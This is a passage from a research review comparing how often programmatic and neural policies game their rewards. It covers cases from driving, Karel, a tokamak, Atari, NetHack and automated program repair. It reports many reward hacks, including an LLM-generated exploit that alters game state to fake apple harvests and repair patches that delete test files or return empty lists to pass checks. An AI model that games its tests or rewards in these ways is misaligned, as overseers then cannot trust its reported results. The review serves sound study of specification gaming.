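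The results on the Aalborg track are the clearest evidence against the idea that programs have a built-in advantage. In those runs, the cautious neural policies lapped faster than the program, and every one that learned the track also finished both unseen tracks, making them as reliable as the program on new tracks.

The results from G-Track-1 are less clear. The program's lap time of 1:01 is much closer to the reckless policy's 0:54 than to the cautious policy's 1:17, yet the program finished both unseen tracks. No neural policy in the table drove at the program's pace, so programs could have a real advantage at that pace. A few neural policies trained with β between 0.5 and 1 would have provided the missing comparison.

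The researchers also took the figures for β = 1 from Verma and colleagues' paper instead of retraining those policies, so the two sets of neural runs may differ in more than the reward. By changing the reward, they showed that a neural policy can generalise, but they did not show how it compares with a program trained on the same reward.

### Karel and Parking

The same paper revisited the Karel experiments of Trivedi and colleagues, whose system, LEAPS, searches over vectors of numbers that decode into programs. Trivedi's team trained LEAPS on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and ran its programs on 100×100 grids. The programs could sense only the cells around the robot. One of the neural policies compared with the programs took the whole grid as input. Another took only nearby cells but used an LSTM, a type of network with built-in memory that can be hard to train.

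Lelis's group replaced these with a simple network that took the nearby cells and its own last action as input. The last action serves as a minimal memory. On a staircase, for example, the robot's surroundings can look the same going up as going down, and the last action helps distinguish the two. The table gives the average return on the small grids, then on the large ones. A return of 1 means a complete solution.

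| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program (LEAPS) | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 |
| LSTM, nearby cells | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| Simple network, nearby cells and last action | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

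The simple network matched or beat the programs on all five tasks. In the maze, a robot that sees only its surroundings can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A robot that sees the whole grid can pick up many other patterns, some of which hold only in small mazes. Matching the sensors wasn't enough, though, because the LSTM also saw only nearby cells and still did badly.

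The simple network had an advantage in tuning. The researchers tried 216 combinations of training settings for it but took the LEAPS results unchanged from the earlier paper.

In the Parking task, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The gap is 12 to 13.5 units long in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The programs are state machines with a few modes, each with a fixed action such as "forward and left", and conditions for switching between them. On average, the programs solved 26 percent of the training cases and 16 percent of the test cases. The neural policies solved 86 percent in training and 18 percent in the test.

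Whether the programs or the neural policies generalised better depends on the measure. Between training and test, the neural policies' success rate fell by 68 percentage points and the programs' by only 10, but the neural policies still solved slightly more of the test cases. Two of 30 program runs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 neural runs did. The programs' drop was small partly because they did poorly in training, since a policy that fails three quarters of its training cases can fall by at most 25 points. Similarly, if a researcher measures gaming by the gap between the proxy score and the true score, a policy that earns almost no proxy reward will appear to game very little.

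*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* also proposes a new maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works. FunSearch, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well, found breadth-first search, a standard method that explores outwards from the start until it reaches the goal. Here the mismatch favours the program, which read the whole map, including the position of the goal, while the neural policies sensed only nearby cells. The program solved every test maze, and the neural policies averaged about 0.1. The FunSearch result is from a single run.

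### Weak optimisation as a rival explanation

The TORCS experiments measure generalisation, so they can't show whether programs game their objectives less often than networks do. Leike and colleagues class a problem as one of specification when the visible reward doesn't match the hidden measure of performance, and as one of robustness when the two match but the agent fails because conditions have changed. A car that crashes on a new track earns little reward there, so it hasn't exploited the reward.

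They do show how a weaker optimiser can make a representation look safer. On Aalborg, Verma and colleagues' neural policy earned an average reward of 71.2 per time step and the program 54.9. The neural policy earned more reward in training but then crashed on the unseen tracks, and a reader could easily have attributed the crashes to its being a network. Lelis's group conjectures that programs would crash too if the search found ones better optimised for the training tracks, but it didn't test this. The language may also have limited the program's reward, because the accelerator program above can only move the engine towards one of two fixed speeds.

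Language models show a similar ambiguity in Çağatan and Zhao's version of a tomato-watering task, where an agent can raise its visible reward by tampering with its own observations. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both, so it showed no sign of gaming and did slightly more real watering. But the visible reward can reach about 55, and these averages don't show whether Qwen would still show no gaming if its visible reward were as high as GPT-5-mini's.

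If restricting the search to programs reduced gaming, it matters why to anyone relying on that restriction. If the search was just weak, the protection disappears when someone improves the search or runs it longer, and stopping a neural policy's training early might have worked as well. An experimenter can check by giving the program search a much larger budget and watching whether the true score falls as the proxy score rises.

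The 2026 revision of the re-analysis, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues), concludes that a representation supports generalisation if it can express a policy that generalises and the search can find that policy. It found that the languages in the earlier studies allowed much the same policies as the networks. Languages like these may well allow much the same exploits.

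### The missing experiment

No published study appears to change only the representation and count exploits. Researchers who compare programs with networks usually measure something else. For example, *Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) compares how well the two kinds of agent survive across 4,000 trials.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a study. It introduces Atari players called SCoBots, which receive a list of objects and the relations between them, such as distances, and choose actions with a readable decision tree. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but she can also earn points by punching monkeys on the ground floor. Neither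 the SCoBots nor the ordinary neural agents, which saw the screen as pixels, completed the levels. The SCoBots gained more from the exploit, averaging 2,777 points compared with 790 for the neural agents. Human players averaged 3,035.

An extra reward for moving towards the joey fixed the behaviour and led the SCoBots to complete the level in every evaluation. Their average score also rose to 4,050 points, which suggests that punching monkeys was an easy strategy to find but not the best one.

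The comparison is a flawed test of representation because the two kinds of agent had different inputs, each configuration had only three seeds, and the decision trees were copies of small neural networks. Such copies can be very faithful. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) turned neural policies into short Python programs that matched or beat the originals' scores on six of eight Atari games. A readable copy of a network that has learned to punch monkeys will probably do the same, so the result is weak evidence about a search that looks for programs directly.

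The grid boat race would be an easy place to run the missing experiment. A program search and a neural policy could each do 30 runs with the same sensors and the same four moves, then repeat the test with a fifth action, "next cell clockwise", available to both. If the fifth action reduces gaming equally for both, the choice of actions explains the reduction. If it reduces gaming only for the program search, the cause lies in the programs or in how the search ranks them. Laps and the back-and-forth trick earn the same visible reward, so among runs that reach the maximum, a difference in how often the boat sails laps can't come from one search being better at earning reward.

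## Choosing what the agent can observe and do

A domain-specific language makes policies readable, and it also fixes the agent's interface, meaning what the agent can observe and which actions it can take. If programs game their reward less often than neural policies do, the narrow interface may be the reason. A designer could then get that benefit by giving a neural policy the same few sensors and actions.

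### Coarse and fine actions

The most direct evidence on the interface comes from experiments with neural policies. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin for a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Each proxy was paired with a true reward that the agents never trained on. Larger networks earned less true reward on five of the nine proxies. On four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly because the agent switched to a different strategy above a certain network size.

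In the traffic task, the policy sets the acceleration of each car it controls. The researchers rounded this number to the nearest multiple of a step size ε and kept the network the same size. If ε is 0.5, for example, a requested acceleration of 0.6 becomes 0.5. A smaller ε gives the policy finer control over acceleration. As ε decreased, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell. The agents with coarse actions earned about as much proxy reward as the others, so weaker optimisation can't explain their higher true reward.

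The reason coarse steps helped is less clear. The true reward in the traffic tasks penalises acceleration as well as long commutes. Rounding turns small accelerations into zero, so coarse steps may have removed constant small corrections that the proxy didn't penalise enough. If so, rounding helped because it suited this objective, and coarse actions might not help on another task. The test also covers only one task and one network size, which is small by today's standards.

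Pan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on observations in the epidemic task. The agent sees test results, not the true number of infections, so testing more of the population gives it better information. The proxy reward includes infections and the severity of social distancing, while the true reward also includes political cost. With more testing, the proxy reward stayed similar and the true reward fell slightly. Better information may have let the agent tighten the rules before the public could see an outbreak, and the researchers treat such early tightening as politically costly.

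### Exploits made of ordinary actions

In one version of the traffic task, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed across all the cars. Small networks merged their cars and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic no longer had to make room. This raised the average speed, but the cars left on the ramp also raised the average commute time.

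Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is on the ramp, all with 3 kilometres to go. If the tenth car merges and everyone drives at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25 and every trip takes 120 seconds. If it stops on the ramp and the others drive at 30, the average speed is 27 and their trips take 100 seconds, but the tenth car never arrives.

Coarse actions don't prevent this exploit, because a car can brake to a standstill in large steps as easily as in small ones. Writing the policy as a program doesn't prevent it either, since "forever: brake" is far shorter than any program that merges. Removing braking from the action set would block the exploit, but a car on a ramp sometimes has to stop. A single command such as "merge into the next gap" might work better, since the car could wait for a gap but not ignore one.

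The number of actions available to an agent is a poor guide to how much it can game its reward. The epidemic agent could only tighten the rules, loosen them or leave them alone. With a proxy that ignored political cost, agents with larger networks tightened the rules early, while hospitals still looked quiet, and the true reward dropped. The insulin agent set a single number every five minutes. Its true reward was based on total cost, which rose with larger networks because they reduced the patient's health risk with extra insulin that cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. The Riverraid agent had 18 actions, yet its true reward didn't fall on either proxy as the networks grew, although longer training lowered it on one of them. Some Riverraid agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues, which earned them reward for surviving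 without shooting.

### Taking an action away

Sometimes a designer can remove the actions that an exploit depends on. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) trained neural networks in simulation to control one. The network reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times a second. The reward measured how closely the plasma matched its targets, such as position, current and shape. During training, exceeding an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, ended the run and incurred a large penalty.

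These limits did not cover everything the physicists cared about. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's lead researchers, about a controller that kept the plasma stable with auxiliary coils meant for a different purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists were afraid that something would break and asked the team not to use the controller again. The team removed those coils from the network's actions and retrained it, and the new controller held the plasma without the strain.

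Removing the coils was probably easier than correcting the reward. Penalizing strain would have required modelling the mechanical load, whereas the simulator modelled the plasma and the electrical circuits. The fix also did not depend on using programs, since the controller was a neural network before and after. A program search with all 19 coils among its primitives could have found the same harmful strategy.

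The team learned which coils to remove by running the controller on a real reactor. Engineers already knew not to stabilise a plasma that way, but nobody had built that knowledge into the training. Ruling out every unconventional use of the coils from the start would have excluded the harmful behaviour, but also one that Degrave and colleagues present as promising. They report that their network learned to sustain the current in the plasma by combining two groups of coils that conventional controllers typically keep strictly separate.

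An action can also do more than its designer intended. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which agents could move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were standing on the ground. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and use this force to ride it to the hiders' shelter. Wrapping the same force in a command called "walk" would have made a program easier to read, but the seekers could still have ridden the box. To prevent that, the designer would have had to make the command work only on the ground.

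### Narrowing what the agent sees

Exploits can depend on observations as well as actions. Peter Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues include, trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching new screens. The software compared a shrunken copy of each screen with the ones it had stored and gave a reward if none was similar enough. The agent soon left the first room but then stayed in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking about, because the moving parts kept combining into new screens. Three different-looking people who can each stand in any of 20 cells make almost 7,000 pictures, even without the water and flowers.

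Dharna and colleagues suggest that this would not have happened if the agent had observed only that flowers were present, not their exact shape and colour. That is true only if the novelty reward uses the same simplified description. An agent that sees "flowers" but earns reward for each new arrangement of pixels could still learn to stay beside them. Dharna and colleagues also warn that the agent might find a new source of endless novelty within the simplified description.

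To fix this, Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, without changing what the agent observed. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden, later trained an agent that completed the early part of the game (*Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), but they still found agents exploiting particular reward signals.

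Removing an observation worked well in the Atari game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues trained their SCoBots to play it and inspected the decision tree that chooses the actions. The tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and made little use of the ball's position. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the paddle's height and the ball's height have a correlation above 99 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

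The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it playing. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary neural agents fell to the level of random play, although maps of the pixels that mattered to the neural agents had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. When the researchers left the opponent out of the list of objects, the resulting SCoBots could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

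The original agents scored well at ordinary Pong and failed only when the game changed, so they weren't gaming their reward. Removing the opponent from their inputs is still relevant to gaming, because an agent can't base its behaviour on something it can't observe. The readable tree helped the researchers find the problem, but changing the inputs fixed it. Because the tree is a copy of a neural network, that change affected what a neural network learned.

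Deleting a feature doesn't always delete the information in it. In another test, Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as the distance between two objects but kept the objects' positions. The decision trees did worse on six of nine games, while the neural versions did noticeably worse on only one, because a network can compute the relations from the positions. The form of the policy does matter here. If an exploit depended on a distance, removing that distance from a language without arithmetic might block it. With a neural network, the designer would also have to remove the positions, which the agent may need for the intended task.

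Choosing the inputs also has no effect on an exploit that doesn't depend on them. The SCoBots that punched monkeys in Kangaroo already received a list of objects as input. They also needed to see the monkeys to play the game as intended, so there was no obvious object to remove from the list.

### Programs with more access than actions

Programs restrict what an agent can observe and do only if their language is restrictive, and general-purpose code can let the agent do more. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that searching over executable code is probably more prone to reward hacking than searching over more restricted objects.

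In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write Python policies for two games in which ten agents share a world. In one of them, Cleanup, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Apples grow back only while a nearby river is clean enough, and an agent loses 1 point each time it cleans, so each agent has an incentive to leave the cleaning to the others. A policy can choose from nine actions at each step. However, the Python policies also received the live environment object, which holds the game's state. They could directly alter that state as well as read it, which an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't do.

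In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote policies and revised them three times based on the results. There were 24 runs, three for each combination of game, model and kind of feedback, with two of each. Some of the best policies used their access to the game's state to divide the map into territories, giving each cell to the agent that could reach it soonest. Gallego found no evidence of gaming. If the runs are comparable, finding no exploits in 24 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 12 percent.

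Gallego then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for exploits. It produced five, all of which passed the automatic safety checks on the code. In each test, one agent used the exploit for 1,000 steps of Cleanup. The other nine either simply walked to the nearest apple or ran optimised policies that also cleaned the river. The table gives the score of the agent with the exploit.

| Exploit | Score among simple collectors | Score among optimised policies |
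|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 17 | 104 |
| Jump straight to apples | 34 | 1,000 |
| Disable the other agents | 103 | 103 |
| Remove the waste from the river | 765 | 765 |
| Make apples appear | 999 | 999 |
| Combination | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The strongest exploits raised the score to 59 times the baseline, or about the maximum of one apple per step. Among the optimised policies, disabling the other agents did not increase the score, because it also stopped those agents from cleaning the river.

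Some of the exploits also improved Gallego's measures of group performance. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step, and sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, where later is better. The exploit that made apples appear had an efficiency of 5.99, compared with an average of 2.75 for the best set of ordinary policies, and a sustainability of about 500, compared with 433. At that efficiency, the other nine agents earned about 555 points each, so the exploit did not enrich one agent at their expense. Anyone who checked only these figures would mistake it for an excellent cooperative policy. The figures can't serve as an independent measure of the true objective because they are measured in the altered game.

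The study shows that a capable model can find such exploits when asked, but not how often an ordinary search would find them by accident. Other code searches have produced exploits that nobody asked for. The exploits in this study depended on the interface, since a neural policy limited to the nine actions could not have made any apples appear.

Gallego names three standard remedies. A read-only view lets the policy read the game state but not change it. State hashing computes a short fingerprint of the state before and after the policy runs, to detect any change. Process isolation runs the policy as a separate program that can exchange only agreed messages with the game. Gallego sees a tension between these limits and the freedom sophisticated policies need. The tension looks mild in these games, because finding a path or dividing up territory requires only reading the state, while all five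 exploits require changing it.

An agent with read-only access to a simulator's internal state can still exploit the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent could read the network's internal state, which a player of the real game never sees. It found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs in some rounds, but which worked only in the imitation. The agent could not directly change the internal state, but its movements affected what the network predicted next, and Ha and Schmidhuber thought that seeing the internal state made such tricks easier to find. Process isolation does not prevent this if the messages to the policy include the simulator's internal state.

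## Hand-written languages and evolved programs

After deciding what the agent can observe and do, a designer chooses a language and a way to search it. Genetic programming searches a language that people wrote but learns nothing from human programs or play, so it comes close to testing a readable language on its own. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a method in which a person picks the variables, constants and functions that programs may contain and writes a fitness function to score each program, and the computer carries out the search.

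### Mutate, run, score, keep

*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) evolved programs for 61 Atari games. Each program receives the red, green and blue layers of the screen and gives every joystick action a number, and the game executes the action with the highest number. The language consists of general functions such as average, square root and "less than". None of them refers to a ball or an enemy, so the human prior is weak.

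Four numbers describe each of a program's 40 nodes. Two select the node's inputs, one selects its function and one serves as a constant. The search works like this:

1. It fills a program with random numbers, runs it in the game and records the score.
2. It makes nine copies and mutates each one, redrawing about a tenth of the numbers that describe the nodes and 60 percent of those that link nodes to actions.
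3. It runs each copy until the game ends or 18,000 frames have passed, and scores it.
4. It keeps a copy that scores at least as high as the current program. If there is none, it keeps the current program.

The last three steps repeat until the search has scored 10,000 programs, which takes about 1,100 rounds. Most nodes don't feed into any action, so they have no effect. But a new program replaces the current one even if their scores tie, so these nodes can change freely and come into use later.

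Evolved programs aren't always legible. Feldt warned that they are "generally difficult for humans to read" and that people can't debug them in the ordinary way. Wilson and colleagues could read theirs because the programs are small and use only some of their nodes.

### Crouching, punching and hiding in a corner

In Kung-Fu Master, the evolved program alternates between a crouching punch and a sideways movement. It chooses between them using little more than the average brightness of one colour layer, and it mostly chooses the punch. Crouching dodges about half the bullets, and the punch is enough to clear the enemies. The programs from five evolutionary runs averaged 57,400 points, compared with 22,736 for a professional human tester and 40,835 for the best neural agent in the comparison.

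A program from early in the search for Centipede, a shooting game, is simpler still:

```
forever:
    move down and left, and fire
```

One early program goes to the bottom left corner, which is safe from most enemies, and keeps firing without using the screen. Later programs dodge approaching enemies, but most of them then go back to firing from the corner. The final programs averaged 24,708 points, about twice the human tester's 11,963, while the deep reinforcement learning agents scored between 1,997 and 4,881.

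Wilson and colleagues call this simplicity "disconcerting" and attribute it to the search scoring each program by its total over a whole game. A program that moves around more takes more risks and scores less on average, so the search discards it before further mutations can turn it into a better player. The search does find responsive programs for some games. In Boxing, the program advances on its opponent with a series of jabs and traps it against the ropes, which requires tracking the opponent's position. It averaged 38 points, against the tester's 4.

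Neural networks can also play Atari games without seeing the screen. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which Hausknecht, Lehman and others evolved controllers, including neural networks, for 61 Atari games. Controllers that received only a fixed stream of noise did best on seven games, compared with five for controllers that received the pixels. Blind strategies therefore probably result more from the games, and from scoring whole games at once, than from writing the policy as code.

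### Good play or gaming?

Whether these programs game their score depends on what the designer wanted. One of the researchers tried the crouching punch by hand and scored higher than when playing normally. This suggests that the punch is good play, but it still only compares scores. The hero of Kung-Fu Master has to fight through a temple floor by floor and free a captive, so counting the floors cleared would settle the question. If the program clears as many floors as a person with the same score, it plays well, though repetitively. If it stays on an early floor and punches whoever appears, it is gaming the score, as the SCoBots did by punching monkeys in Kangaroo.

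Centipede has no captive to free, only enemies that keep coming. A player who survives longer and shoots more of them is meeting the game's objective, even from a corner. But a researcher may have wanted a program that plays by watching the screen, and the corner program doesn't do that. Blacking out the screen would prove this, because the program's score wouldn't change.

Sending more enemies into the corner would test only how fragile the program is, as hiding the opponent's paddle did for the Pong agents.

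Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) had to make similar judgements in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They collected 32 anecdotes from researchers and separated flawed scoring rules and exploited bugs from surprising but valid solutions. Among the valid solutions is a digital organism that had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost fitness for every step off it. The organism couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected it to overshoot by one step, but it counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Whether that is a clever solution or an exploit depends on whether the task was to follow this trail or trails in general. Testing the organism on a trail of a different length would distinguish between these two abilities.

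### Faults in the simulator

Feldt also evolved programs to control a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets their brake pressure. The program has to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, without overloading the brakes, the airframe or the pilot.

Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. When a force was too large for the computer to store, the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, just as a counter that can hold numbers up to 65,535 goes back to 0 when it should reach 65,536. Zero force means no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so braking violently enough earned a perfect score.

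The simple rule "apply maximum pressure" may have been enough to trigger the fault, and it is shorter than any rule that adapts the pressure to the aircraft. A language that capped the pressure could have blocked the exploit, but the designer would have needed to know where the overflow began. In the 1998 paper, Feldt calls it crucial that the evaluation environment has no errors, because the environment scores every program and is therefore a single point of failure.

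Searches over neural policies find such faults too. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a similar loop to train a network with 1.7 million weights. Each round made 798 variants by adding random noise to the weights, played a game with each, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. In Q*bert, a game about hopping between platforms, this search found two bugs. One let the agent lure an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The agent earned points for the kill without losing a life, so it could repeat this. The other bug appeared after the agent completed the first level with a particular sequence of actions. The platforms began to blink, the game never moved on to the next level, and the agent collected nearly a million points.

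The blinking bug was unreliable. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Those figures are consistent with a bug that yielded nearly a million points in about a quarter of the games and little in the rest. Each game began with a random number of idle steps, which may have disrupted the sequence that triggered the bug.

Wilson and colleagues' programs also played Q*bert, but they averaged only 770 points, so they probably found neither bug. This is weak evidence that programs are safer, because the programs had barely learned to play compared with the human tester, who scored 13,455. Their search also evaluated only 10,000 programs, while 1,000 rounds of the neural search would evaluate almost 800,000 networks.

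The games also differed. In Wilson and colleagues' version, the game had a 25 percent chance at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. A sequence of 20 precisely timed changes of action would run as intended only 0.3 percent of the time. This noise makes long, exact exploits harder for any kind of policy, so a designer could add it without restricting the search to programs.

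### People gaming the score in NetHack

The 2021 NetHack Challenge set hand-written bots against learned agents. To win NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from deep in a dungeon of about 50 levels and bring it back out. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, explain that the contest ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score. Nobody won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. Score is a loose proxy for progress. Human winners average 6.98 million points, but a player can win with as few as 12,200, and some experts try to win with a low score.

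Hand-written bots took the top three places, and the best one's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Hambro and colleagues conclude that many teams prioritized score over descending into the dungeon.

The clearest cases of staying on the first level are the entries that came first and third in the neural track. Dharna and colleagues say the agents learned to do this, which fits the third-placed entry, trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. But the winner, RAPH, was a hybrid that used a neural network for fights and human-written rules for exploring the dungeon, so its staying on the first level was probably a human decision.

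RAPH and the second-placed hand-written bot also seem to have ended some games early once they had reached a certain score. Under the contest's rules, if an entry's median is 5,000 points, a game that ends with 6,000 helps it as much as one that ends with 60,000, and stopping early saves evaluation time. Here people exploited a scoring rule with ordinary, readable code.

The overall winner, a hand-written bot called AutoAscend, is harder to judge. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) reports that it stays on the first level until its character reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly. That may simply be prudent, because weak characters die quickly on deeper levels. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) found in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that in some games it spends a very large number of turns on the first level and never leaves, while in others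 it gets as far as level 11. Its deepest level averaged 3.1, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for the neural agents they trained to imitate it. AutoAscend therefore made more progress towards the game's goal than those agents did, even though it deliberately waited on the first level.

Waiting can also be dangerous, though, because agents easily run out of food if they don't explore, as Hambro and colleagues point out. In 32 percent of AutoAscend's deaths, the character had fainted from hunger. Someone could test whether the rule is prudent by lowering the threshold from experience level 8 to 6 or 4. If the bot then got deeper but scored less, the higher threshold was raising its score while limiting how deep it got.

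*LuckyMera* (2023) reports that BotHack, an earlier hand-written bot and the first bot to win NetHack, did so mostly by using an exploit that the current version no longer allows. Because BotHack did win the game, using the exploit counts as specification gaming only if its author wanted skilful play and not just a win.

### What a readable language removes

A short program can't contain a long list of arbitrary actions. In the toy boat language, 20 moves with no pattern would take 80 bits, compared with 8 for circling. A tight limit on program length should therefore rule out exploits that depend on a long, exact sequence of actions, as the blinking bug in Q*bert may. The limit would still allow a long sequence that a short rule can generate.

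Exploits that are simple rules also survive, such as braking as hard as possible or luring an enemy off a platform. Such a rule can include a condition that defeats a test. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ofria with small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The copying rate still rose later, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying whenever they received those inputs.

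Ofria then randomised the test inputs, but programs still passed the test by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the real environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

These anecdotes don't show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and researchers have little reason to submit a run in which nothing odd happened. An exploit is also easier to notice in a few lines of code than in 1.7 million weights, which could make programs seem more prone to exploits than they are. Wilson and colleagues describe strategies for only three of their 61 games, and all three were among the nine games they had used to tune the search.

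Among the NetHack finalists, Hambro and colleagues single out two of the four neural entries for staying on the first level, and none of the four hand-written ones. If the type of entry made no difference, there would still be a 21 percent chance that both were neural. The finalists also qualified by score, which favours entries that game the score.

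## Priors learned from human examples

Automated program repair shows most clearly what a search gains by learning from human-written code, because researchers have run several kinds of search on the same bugs. A repair system starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It tries small changes to the code, called patches, and accepts a patch if the program then passes every test. The proxy reward is passing the tests, and the true objective is a program that works. Because every candidate is code, researchers can compare repair systems that differ in their human prior but not in the form of their candidates.

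### How a wrong patch passes every test

Long and Rinard's *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* describes a bug in the software that runs PHP programs. PHP should report an error when a program reads a character past the end of a string, but not when the program calls isset, which only checks whether the character exists. PHP reported an error in both cases. One of the 6,957 tests for this version of PHP exposed the bug.

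The correct patch puts a condition in front of the line that reports the error, so that isset skips that line. A wrong patch makes the surrounding function return early, which also avoids the error message but skips the later lines that store a result. The test that exposed the bug doesn't check the stored result, so the wrong patch passes all 6,957 tests. This is a plain case of specification gaming. Researchers say such a patch overfits the tests, because it gives the right output in the cases tested and the wrong output in others.

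### GenProg and Kali

GenProg is a repair system that evolves patches by genetic programming and scores them by the number of tests they pass. Lehman and colleagues include three of its exploits in their collection. In the first, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort a list, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the second, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched reference output stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all its competitors. In the third, programs had a limit on processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

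Process isolation, one of Gallego's remedies for game-playing code, could have protected the reference files. It would not stop a program from returning an empty list, which takes only an ordinary return statement. A prior learned from human examples might make that solution less likely, since programmers rarely fix a sorting function by making it return an empty list.

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the 414 patches behind that figure and found that only 110 produced the right output on the tests. The rest had passed because the test software was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program finished without signalling a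 failure, not whether the image was correct. The patched version of PHP also ran PHP's test script, so a patch that crashed PHP could crash the script too. GenProg could then count the crash as a pass.

Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Only 5 of the original 414 were correct, and they repaired 2 of the 105 defects. A deletion passes when the failing test is the only one that uses a feature, because removing the feature also removes the failure. Some patches to libtiff removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

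Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only delete functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return, or removes a statement. For the defects where it found a passing patch, it had only about 700 to 1,700 candidates, and a programmer could understand any of them at a glance. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. For the other 24 of Kali's 27 defects, the search produced only wrong patches that passed the tests. Using simple, legible edits did not prevent exploits, and in this case restricting the search to deletions favored them.

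The researchers also gave GenProg better tests, including one for each fault they had found in its patches. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none. Stronger tests blocked the exploits but did not lead the search to correct repairs. Either GenProg's search space held few correct repairs, or the search had nothing to guide it toward them. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a candidate that was nearly right usually scored no better than the original program.

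Two of the researchers, Long and Rinard, also built a competing repair system, which gave them a stake in GenProg's failure. However, for each patch they judged wrong, the team supplied a test that exposes the fault, so other researchers can check the findings.

### Testing the same patches in a different order

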